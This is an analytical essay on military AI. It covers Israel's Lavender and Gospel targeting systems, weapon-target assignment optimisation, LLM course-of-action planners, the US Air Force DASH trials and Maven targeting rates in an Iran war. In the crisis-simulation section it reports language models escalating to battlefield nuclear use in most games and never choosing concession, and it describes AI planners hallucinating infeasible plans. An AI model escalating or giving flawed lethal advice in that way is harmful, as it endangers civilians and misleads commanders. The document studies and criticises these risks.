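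The training data contain no confirmed civilians, so a high score for an unlabelled man may be a discovery or a false positive, and it is impossible to tell which from the data alone. The known suspects may also differ from the rest of the group, for example because the military found most of them through their phones.

Nobody has published the list of inputs. Human Rights Watch takes its best clues from a 2021 book that describes a very similar "target machine", written by Yossi Sariel, the head of the signals intelligence unit 8200. The signs that the book treats as suspicious include having links to known suspects, being in a chat group with one, and frequently changing phones or addresses. Civilians in a war zone also have many reasons to change both, because of bombing and evacuation orders.

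One officer said that the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, about 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Officers reportedly chose the score above which a person became a potential target, and a lower threshold would have produced a longer list, so the figure should not be read as a count of militants.

According to the investigation, intelligence staff checked samples of Lavender's list by hand for the first two weeks of the war, found that 90 per cent of the names were right, and then stopped checking. Because they sampled only people the software had already marked, this figure measures precision and doesn't show how many militants the software missed. If it held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. According to the investigation's summary in Longreads (2024), some of those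 wrongly marked had only a loose connection to militants, or none.

The 90 per cent figure may be too high. It would mean the software wrongly marked 3,700 of more than two million civilians, or fewer than two in every thousand. That error rate would be impressively low for a method with no confirmed civilians in its training data, so the figure's reliability depends heavily on how carefully the staff checked the sample.

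Human review should have caught some of the mistakes, but the officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check would not catch a male teacher or aid worker listed because of his contacts; it only removes women. At that pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. One reviewer told the Guardian that he added nothing except a "stamp of approval".

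Another tool, reportedly called Where's Daddy?, used phone locations to alert operators when a marked person entered a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military has a tool that does this. It also warns that phones are an unreliable way to locate people, who change numbers and devices in emergencies. Errors accumulate when one tool feeds another. If nine in ten marked people were militants and, independently, nine in ten phones were with their owners, only 81 of every 100 alerts would correctly locate a militant.

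### Gospel and the Israeli military's reply

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures as targets. Finding a tunnel entrance may be close to object detection, but the categories that Human Rights Watch lists from press reports also include the family homes of suspected militants. Nothing in a satellite image distinguishes such a home from the house next door, so the suggestion can be no better than the information about who lives there. Another category, "power targets", reportedly consists of civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. Classifying these structures correctly would not make them lawful targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues quote a source who said that staff had no time to examine each target in depth and felt that superiors judged them by how many they produced.

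Israel's armed forces reject much of this. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026) says that Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. The paper describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target.

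Some of the disagreement may arise because the IDF describe what analysts must do, while Abraham's sources describe what they say officers did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate. Christopher Elliott, whose analysis Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, similarly suggests that the military intended Lavender as a store of intelligence but may have used it to validate targets.

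The two sides also disagree about what the software does. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. Yet in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave a presentation about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch thinks the tool was Lavender or was built on the same technology. The denial is hard to reconcile with the presentation, unless the military had stopped using the tool or counts only an analyst's final decision as identifying someone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to the systems.

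## How software generates and ranks combat options

After a board validates a target, staff must choose how to attack it. Air-defence crews make a similar choice when they divide interceptors among several incoming missiles. Software can treat either choice as an optimisation problem by scoring each option and searching for the one with the best score. People must decide beforehand what the score measures.

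### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers have worked since the 1950s on how to share out a limited stock of weapons among targets. They call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) sets out its standard form. A defender wants to minimise

expected loss = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

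Here Vᵢ is the damage that threat i would do if it got through, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one interceptor of type j stops it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of interceptors of that type fired at it. The product (Π) multiplies the interceptors' chances of missing to give the chance that they all miss. The software multiplies that chance by Vᵢ and adds up the results for all threats. The crew cannot fire more interceptors than it has. An attacker can use the same formula, with Vᵢ as the value of each enemy target and the sum as the value expected to survive.

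Suppose one missile (threat 1, value 10) is heading for an airbase and another (threat 2, value 6) for a fuel depot. The crew has two interceptors. Interceptor A stops threat 1 with probability 0.8 and threat 2 with probability 0.7, while interceptor B stops them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. The last column of the table adds a penalty of 1 for assigning A to threat 2, because that interception would scatter debris over houses.

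| Assignment | Loss from threat 1 | Loss from threat 2 | Expected loss | With debris penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at threat 1, B at threat 2 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| A at threat 2, B at threat 1 | 10 × 0.4 = 4.0 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Both at threat 1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Both at threat 2 | 10.0 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.26 | 11.26 | 12.26 |

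Without the penalty, sending the better interceptor against the more valuable threat leaves an expected loss of 6.2. Swapping the two interceptors lowers it to 5.8, an improvement that a crew under pressure could easily miss. B is a fair substitute for A against threat 1 but a poor one against threat 2, so the swap adds 2 to the expected loss at the airbase and takes 2.4 off the expected loss at the depot.

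The formula assumes that the interceptors miss independently. If both steer by the same faulty radar track, they will probably both miss, so the real chance that a threat gets through can be higher than the table implies.

### Why software cannot check every assignment

If every interceptor can go to any threat, the number of possible assignments is the number of threats raised to the power of the number of interceptors. Two interceptors and two threats allow four assignments, ten of each allow ten billion, and twenty of each allow about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need more than three billion years to check all 10²⁶. Adding one more interceptor would multiply that time by twenty.

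Weapon assignment is hard to solve because the value of sending an interceptor at a threat depends on what else the crew has sent there. A huge number of combinations doesn't by itself make a problem hard. If each worker has to take exactly one job, for example, fast methods can find the best matching without listing them all. Lloyd and Witsenhausen showed in 1986 that weapon assignment is NP-complete, as *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) recounts, and no known method is sure to find the best assignment quickly in every large case.

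Software therefore often computes a good answer that may not be the best one. A common shortcut assigns one weapon at a time, each time choosing the assignment that most reduces the expected loss. In the example, it first assigns A to threat 1, which reduces the loss by 8. It then assigns B to threat 2, which reduces the loss by 1.8, because a second shot at threat 1 would reduce it by only 1.2. The resulting expected loss is 6.2. The shortcut misses the better answer, with a loss of 5.8, because it never changes the first assignment.

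Other methods start from many assignments and improve them by trial and error. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites genetic algorithms, which combine parts of good solutions, and methods modelled on ants searching for food. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) proposes an algorithm that lets several agents divide targets among themselves with little communication. An officer shown a "recommended option" may not know whether the software proved it was the best or only found nothing better in the time available.

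### Who sets the weights

The debris penalty reverses the ranking in the table. It raises the score for sending A at threat 2 to 6.8, where lower is better, so the software recommends sending A at threat 1. Any penalty above 0.4 would reverse the ranking. The recommendation changed because of the penalty someone assigned to debris falling on houses, while the missiles and interceptors stayed the same.

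The other inputs matter as much. Even without a penalty, the ranking flips if staff rate the airbase at 13 instead of 10, or if A's real chance of stopping threat 2 is 0.63 instead of 0.7. Overestimating A's chance by that much is plausible. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that armed forces consistently overestimate their weapons before using them in war.

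Whoever sets the values, probabilities and penalties therefore determines much of the choice before the battle starts. That person may be a commander, or an engineer who picked a number so the program would run. The officer on duty can reject the recommendation but may never learn that a different penalty, such as 0.3, would have reversed it.

Designers also have to decide whether to treat a concern as a penalty or a constraint. A large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh a penalty. If staff raise the value of the fuel depot from 6 to 8, the software goes back to sending A over the houses, even with the penalty (7.4 against 7.6). A constraint removes that option however highly staff value the depot. The ban on attacking civilians fits a constraint, and software can delete everything on the no-strike list before ranking. Proportionality fits neither form well, because the law sets neither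 a penalty weight nor a fixed limit for civilian harm.

Planners can also keep their goals separate instead of adding them up. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) treats the survival of targets and the number of weapons used as separate goals, in a problem that typically needs an answer within seconds. Such software searches for the Pareto frontier, the set of options that cannot do better on one goal without doing worse on another. In the air-defence example without the debris penalty, firing nothing leaves an expected loss of 16, firing only A leaves 8, and firing both A and B leaves 5.8. A commander who sees all three options can consider whether more missiles are likely tonight and whether a reduction of 2.2 justifies using up B. If the designer had instead built in a penalty of 3 per interceptor,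 the software would have recommended holding B back, and the commander might not have known that the penalty was the reason.

Some aims have no obvious measure, and planners are tempted to count something else instead. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian army, gives the example of the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, which measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the count was a poor guide to the enemy's will to continue. A later study found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought it an effective measure. Software designed to maximise such a count would have ranked highest the options that raised it most, even if they did little to achieve the actual aim.

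### Language models that write plans

An assignment is only part of a course of action, which also needs routes, timing, escorts and a reason why the parts should work together. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to produce whole plans with large language models. In the usual procedure, staff write a prompt describing the mission, the terrain and the forces on both sides, and add extracts from military doctrine. The model then drafts one or more plans, a simulation plays them out, and staff or other software use the results to revise them.

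COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army's research laboratory, is an early and well-documented case. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a version that also accepts images. The prompt listed forms of manoeuvre, such as the flank attack and the frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks. The model had to give every friendly unit exactly one command, either to attack a particular enemy unit or to move to a point and fight anything on the way. It also had to generate an explanation of why each plan was feasible, acceptable in its risks and suited to the mission. That explanation helps a reader follow the plan but is no evidence that the plan would work, because the same model generated both.

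The test scenario was a river crossing in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units, nine of them armour, had to cross by several bridges, destroy the enemy and take an objective on the far side. The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each that retreated over a bridge it had crossed.

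Using text input and no human help, COA-GPT produced plans that scored higher on average than those of earlier AI systems trained on the same scenario, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles. Human feedback raised the scores further. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score.

That comparison is uneven because the expert steered the units throughout each game, whereas COA-GPT gave one set of orders at the start. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may explain why its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. The feedback also supplied a good part of the plan. In the second round it included instructions to have only the scout unit control a certain bridge, split the ground force in two and send both groups towards the enemy's artillery. The enemy was the game's built-in opponent, which held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol,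 so the test could not show how a plan would fare against an enemy that reacted to it.

Under the score's weights, losing a friendly unit subtracts as much as destroying an enemy unit adds, whether the friendly unit is a tank force or a scout. The score does not include civilians. A commander who cared most about keeping the tanks for the next battle would want a different option ranked first.

COA-GPT was still experimental in July 2026, when the Army took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), soldiers can now show what they intend by drawing on a shared map instead of describing it in words. The Army says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but gives no results on the quality of the plans.

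Newer designs put more effort into checking plans. In *IFPV* (2026), several language-model agents draft a plan and a simulated adversary attacks it. This raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut average operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with a single draft from one model. Both figures come from the system's own simulations, and a plan that survives many rounds against one simulated enemy may be partly tailored to that enemy's behaviour. Researchers have also returned to weapon assignment. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a language model for the dynamic version, in which assignments change as the engagement unfolds.

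*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) criticises most work in this field for concentrating on AI technology and simulations without analysing how staffs plan step by step. There is also demand for automated planning tools below the general staffs. In 2024 the US government invited small companies to propose ways of automating courses of action, according to *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025), which notes that automated systems remain hard to introduce at scale at that level.

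### Language models in simulated crises

A planning tool can mislead a commander by ranking options badly or by leaving some out. If it had drafted only the two plans to bomb the rocket store beside the railway yard, nobody would have compared them with cutting the road. Experiments in which language models play national leaders give some idea of which options the models tend to leave out.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each side announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given only verbal descriptions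 of the actions, without numbers ranking their severity. To represent accidents, a chosen action had a small chance of being replaced by a more violent one.

Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice further. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession in 329 turns, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting positions, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time.

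Behaviour also changed with the scenario. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used battlefield nuclear weapons every time and won six of its eight matches. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, an officer who had tested the model only without deadlines would have had little warning of how it behaved under one.

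Payne's game had no human players, so his results cannot show whether people would have been more cautious. He cites *Human vs. machine* by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and unable to reflect differences between opponents. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the original's milder wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The models in Lamparth's study are now at least two generations old, but the newer ones Payne tested show the same tendency to escalate.

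*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that Payne ran every game in English, and tests whether prompts in another language draw on cultural associations that strengthen restraint. If the language of the prompt matters, two allied staffs could ask the same model the same question in different languages and get different advice.

A model playing a president in a simulation does a very different job from software that matches weapons to targets, and armed forces may retrain models before using them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests three off-the-shelf models for legal and moral risk in military decisions, acknowledges that its results do not prove how specialised military models would behave. But it argues that the risks could plausibly survive retraining, because learned biases are hard to remove. Military staff can guard against missing options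 by listing those they always want to see, including delay and doing nothing, and requiring the software to assess each one.

### The DASH-2 trial

The US Air Force has tested planning software with its own personnel in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second experiment, in July 2025, used a more realistic version of the weapon-target problem. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post, received a target and had to find the best available weapon, along with any supporting aircraft, sensors and data links it needed.

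For an Air Force DASH wargame, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks to write software that ranks combat options. They worked at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, where a reporter watched part of the event for DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The teams tested their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers, who told them what to fix. Each tool produced a ranked list of weapons and in many cases the reasons for the ranking. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, adds that the final runs compared crews working alone with crews using the software.

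Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, gave reporters the best-known figures. People produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced 400 times as many plans per minute. In elapsed time, it was 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, spoke of recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". All these numbers come from the same experiment, so a claimed speed-up means little without a description of what the Air Force measured.

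Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general describes a plan that called for a weapon with an infrared sensor although the sky was cloudy. An expert can recognise such a mistake only by checking the plan against the weather, because the plan otherwise looks reasonable. The general blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build all the checks into the software.

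Officials said the software made about as many errors as people did. They said that about 70 per cent of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent. This means that one fault made about a fifth or more of the tool's recommendations invalid.

Two of the companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew trying to read all 6,000 in that hour would have had 0.6 seconds for each. People can look only at the top of such a list, so the ranking largely determines which options are selected. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund similarly describes a human on the loop as someone who receives all the recommendations from the computer, already in order, and "will then just make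 some final decisions".

### The DASH-3 trial

In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and software had to produce complete courses of action. Seven teams wrote the software tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that only 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The figure for the best software was 97 per cent, and the tools could generate options in under a minute.

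The comparison favours the software in several ways, so this result may not be the reversal of the previous one that it appears to be. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* lists most of them, from an interview with Ohlund. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, including tables of missiles and jammers, and the organisers put them under time pressure on purpose. Some forgot or misremembered what they had read.

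The software received the same material, but developers at the company behind the 97 per cent result had first put all the data into a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. The times of 19 minutes and one minute don't include this work, which someone would have to repeat in a war whenever the situation changed.

The 97 per cent is also the best tool's result, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. Even if all seven tools were equally good, one would come out ahead by luck. If each had a true success rate of 85 per cent and submitted 30 plans, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93 per cent. The official release omits the other tools' results and the number of plans behind each percentage, so readers cannot tell how much of the 97 per cent is luck. It also omits the best human crew's score,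 which would be the natural comparison for the best tool's.

The Air Force sponsored the experiment, judged the plans and published the figures, and no outside body has checked the scoring. The Air Force also has an interest in showing that the programme works, though that doesn't make the figures false. Ohlund volunteered many of the caveats, and General Claude had been open about the errors in DASH-2.

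The simulations also left out some of what makes plans fail. The organisers used unclassified approximations of real weapons data. The simulation only partly included weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH-2, and staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Because the task and conditions differed from DASH-2's, the rise from unworkable plans to 97 per cent doesn't measure how much the technology improved in two months. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

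DASH-3 supports, at most, the claim that well-prepared software can beat hurried people at an unfamiliar planning task with known data. This is useful because officers in a war will often be hurried and will sometimes face unfamiliar tasks.

### Later rounds

In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. In May 2026 the service combined three functions in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the support that the chosen means would need. Tools from different companies exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

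Errors accumulate along such a chain, as they do with Lavender and the phone-tracking tool. If each of 13 steps were right 97 per cent of the time, the errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only about 67 per cent of finished plans would be free of errors.

In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, which may explain some of the improvement. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the analysis was still under way but early trends resembled those of the previous experiments. Neither article reports what share of the plans was valid.

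Another DASH round followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the scenarios included mid-simulation changes to the rules of engagement and problems based on game theory, in which the best move depends on what the opponent does. These are harder tests than matching weapons to a fixed list of targets, because a rule change can make the previously top-ranked option unlawful, and a planner that assumes a passive enemy will rank options wrongly against one that adapts. The release gives no figures for how well the software handled either type of problem.

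## What faster decisions gain and cost

The DASH trials timed planning software because armed forces expect to profit from speed. Their argument makes four claims:

- The side that decides faster gains an advantage.
- Software shortens the decision.
- The decisions remain about as good as before.
- Rivals will automate anyway, so an armed force that holds back will fall behind.

The claim about rivals makes the matter urgent, but automation would still be a mistake if it saved little time or made decisions much worse.

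### When deciding first helps

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that completes the loop first changes the situation while its opponent is still responding to the old one. The usual conclusion, as ABC 17 News puts it, is that those who get through the loop quickest have an advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for urgent policy attention to military autonomy but accepts that AI is useful in this way. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, as saying that AI tools in the war with Iran allowed "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

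The claim is most convincing for targets that move. If a rocket launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, a staff that cuts its time from twelve minutes to eight becomes able to hit it. But cutting the time from an hour to fifteen minutes would not help, and cutting it from eight minutes to four would add only a margin of safety.

Speed can also matter when decisions take days. US planners prepare air attacks in a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a CSET author saw this cycle repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks. When a couple of dozen known targets suddenly became priorities, he had to wait three or four days for aircraft to attack them.

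Speed matters less against fixed targets, such as bridges, that will still be there tomorrow. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force officer who worked on Project Maven early on, questions the boast of hitting a thousand targets a day. In *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held more than three months into the war, he says ten targets might be enough if they were the right ten. He thinks Iran gave up the conventional fight, which it lost at once, and used thousands of cheap drones to wage an economic war instead. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the same panel that Iranian attacks had probably set back Qatar's gas production by years. Fast targeting may have helped destroy Iran's conventional forces, but it did not stop Iran from doing serious damage by other means.

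### How much time software can save

Suppose a decision takes 100 minutes. Searching, converting and matching data takes 60 of them, and people spend the other 40 judging the results. If software makes the data processing ten times faster, it takes 6 minutes and the total falls to 46, so the whole decision is only a little more than twice as fast.

In general, the total time is J + P/s, where J is judgement time, P is the original processing time and s is the factor by which processing speeds up. Even an infinitely fast computer would leave the 40 minutes of judgement. Judgement's share of the total has risen from 40 to 87 per cent, so a commander who wants a faster decision will try to shorten it next. Cutting judgement to 10 minutes would save 30 minutes and bring the total down to 16, while further improvements to the software could save at most 6 minutes.

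The gain is larger where people do mostly clerical work. If analysts spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data, as Drew Cukor estimated, the same tenfold improvement would cut 100 minutes to 12.7.

Officials who report faster targeting seldom say which steps they timed. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also says that synchronising targeting in Central Command's region now takes hours instead of weeks. The two figures must cover different steps. Seconds are plausible for searching a database or sending an order, but hardly for a commander's decision as well. Shanahan says that even a very quick attack on an unexpected target takes several minutes from nomination to approval.

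According to CSET's estimate for air planning, staff now need about 12 to 18 hours to allocate aircraft and weapons to missions. Software could draft the allocation in minutes, but people would still need a few hours to review and revise it.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven's efficiency is about staffing. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the corps' cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff. CSET dates this result to 2022 and adds that the corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

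An exercise is easier than a war, and some of the 2,000 may have done work that the exercise didn't require. But the difference is so large that much of it is probably real. This is evidence that software saves labour, but it isn't evidence that decisions become faster or more accurate. An army could use 200 people instead of 20, with the extra 180 checking the results, and still need only a tenth of the old staff.

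Cutting the staff to the minimum is also risky, because if the software fails, 20 people cannot do the work of 2,000 by hand. CSET expects that leaders with capable software will be tempted to underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements need.

### What the Iran figures count

Counts of targets, strikes and munitions can't be used interchangeably, because one strike may use several bombs and one target may need several strikes. Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, warns in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that there is no typical ratio for converting one count into another.

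A proposed target may never be struck, because staff may reject it or lack the aircraft to act on it. The figure of 5,000 targets a day, which comes from Katrina Manson, refers to proposals. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes it as the number the system could process once it included language models. One of the early strike figures comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

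| Reported figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | Targets struck | CSIS |
| More than 2,000 in the first 96 hours | Distinct targets struck, with over 2,000 munitions | Task & Purpose |
| About 13,000 | Targets struck | Stanley |
| About 13,000 in 38 days | Strikes | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 1,000 a day, rising to 5,000 | Targets the system can process | GZERO Media |

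Some reports present the number of targets processed as the number attacked. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a second-hand account of an extract from Manson's book, describes American forces "hitting" under a hundred targets a day, then a thousand, then five thousand. At 5,000 a day, US forces would have hit 13,000 targets in less than three days, but they took 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The rise from a hundred to a thousand to five thousand also matches the tenfold and fivefold gains that an unnamed official claimed for computer vision and language models. Both accounts come from Manson's book and the same agency, so neither confirms the other.

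The pace of US strikes fell quickly after the first day. If US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 2,000 in the first 96, they averaged about 330 a day over the next three days. Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon began similarly, with 1,600 declared targets in the first 24 hours and 280 on a day later that week. This pattern suggests that staff had prepared many of the targets before the war.

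The published totals don't separate those targets from the ones staff or software found during the fighting, so they don't show how many Maven found. Shanahan says that in every US conflict, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks of working through the prepared list. Software that finds targets may therefore have more effect in the third week of a war than on the first day. Airwars cites a +972 Magazine report that Israel's air force used to run out of worthwhile targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day, until Gospel supplied new ones faster.

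CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The number of targets a military can hit also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has available. The US military described the firepower of that day as about double that of the first day in Iraq in 2003. Manson told Hendrix that hitting a thousand targets in 24 hours "doesn't have to be because of AI", though Central Command has confirmed that it uses AI tools.

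### Minutes per target

The more targets an AI system proposes, the less time a fixed number of reviewers can spend on each. Suppose ten reviewers are on duty at all times. Together they have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 daily targets, but only 2.9 minutes for each of 5,000. Keeping 14.4 minutes for each of 5,000 targets would take 50 reviewers on duty at all times, or 150 people working eight-hour shifts. If two people had to check every target separately, the original ten reviewers would have 7.2 minutes per check for 1,000 targets and 1.4 minutes for 5,000.

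The calculation assumes the number of reviewers and allows them no breaks. Real reviewers would also spend more time on some targets than others. They might take five seconds to reject a target that is obviously a bus, but argue for an hour about a bank. A target on a prepared list may have had a long review months earlier, although the facts can change afterwards.

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another member of the Council on Foreign Relations panel, gave a more alarming figure of about 70 seconds per decision. He divided one day by a thousand decisions made one after another, which actually gives 86 seconds each. This assumes that a single officer personally approves every target and never sleeps. Several officers can work at once, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a decision. The 20 seconds that Israeli officers described spending on each name from Lavender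 is better evidence of hurried review, because it comes from people who did the work.

### Whether the decisions stay as good

CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates from before and after Maven was introduced. Laboratory tests of the models would not fill this gap. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that such tests reveal little about military operations, where people work under time pressure and within a hierarchy. Shanahan and Feldstein want a review of the Iran campaign that measures how well the systems performed. Shanahan would compare people alone, machines alone and the two together.

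Even if the error rate stays constant, approving more targets produces more errors. If 2 per cent of approved targets are wrong, 1,000 approvals include 20 mistakes and 5,000 include 100. To keep mistakes at 20, reviewers would have to cut the error rate to 0.4 per cent with a fifth of the time for each target. Individual decisions can therefore be as accurate as before while the campaign as a whole includes more mistakes.

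Some evidence suggests that people review targets less carefully as the pace rises. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged the targets. This is one man's experience, but McAuliffe likewise says that faster targeting makes it harder to stay certain of a target's identity and to limit collateral damage. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* argues that as linked systems run faster, people find it harder to catch the errors that pass between them.

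Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the case for speed. In the institute's *U.S. Military Is Using AI to Help Plan Iran Air Attacks*, she argues that the models are so inaccurate that speed is "a cover for indiscriminate targeting". Her conclusion depends on how many errors human reviewers miss, and the US has not published that figure for Iran. Without it, outsiders also cannot verify officials' claims that the system works.

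Critics raised the issue in Washington on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses told members of Congress that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five listed witnesses included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing presented the critics' case with little opportunity to test it against the operators' evidence.

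### Whether rivals will automate anyway

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators in spring 2026 that "We absolutely have to stay ahead", and listed targeting cycles among the things AI improves. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports the remark alongside lawmakers' worries about missing guardrails. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. His example is a weapon that fires by itself when its sensor detects movement. He offers no evidence of the four countries' plans, and a country could build such a weapon without letting software make its generals' decisions.

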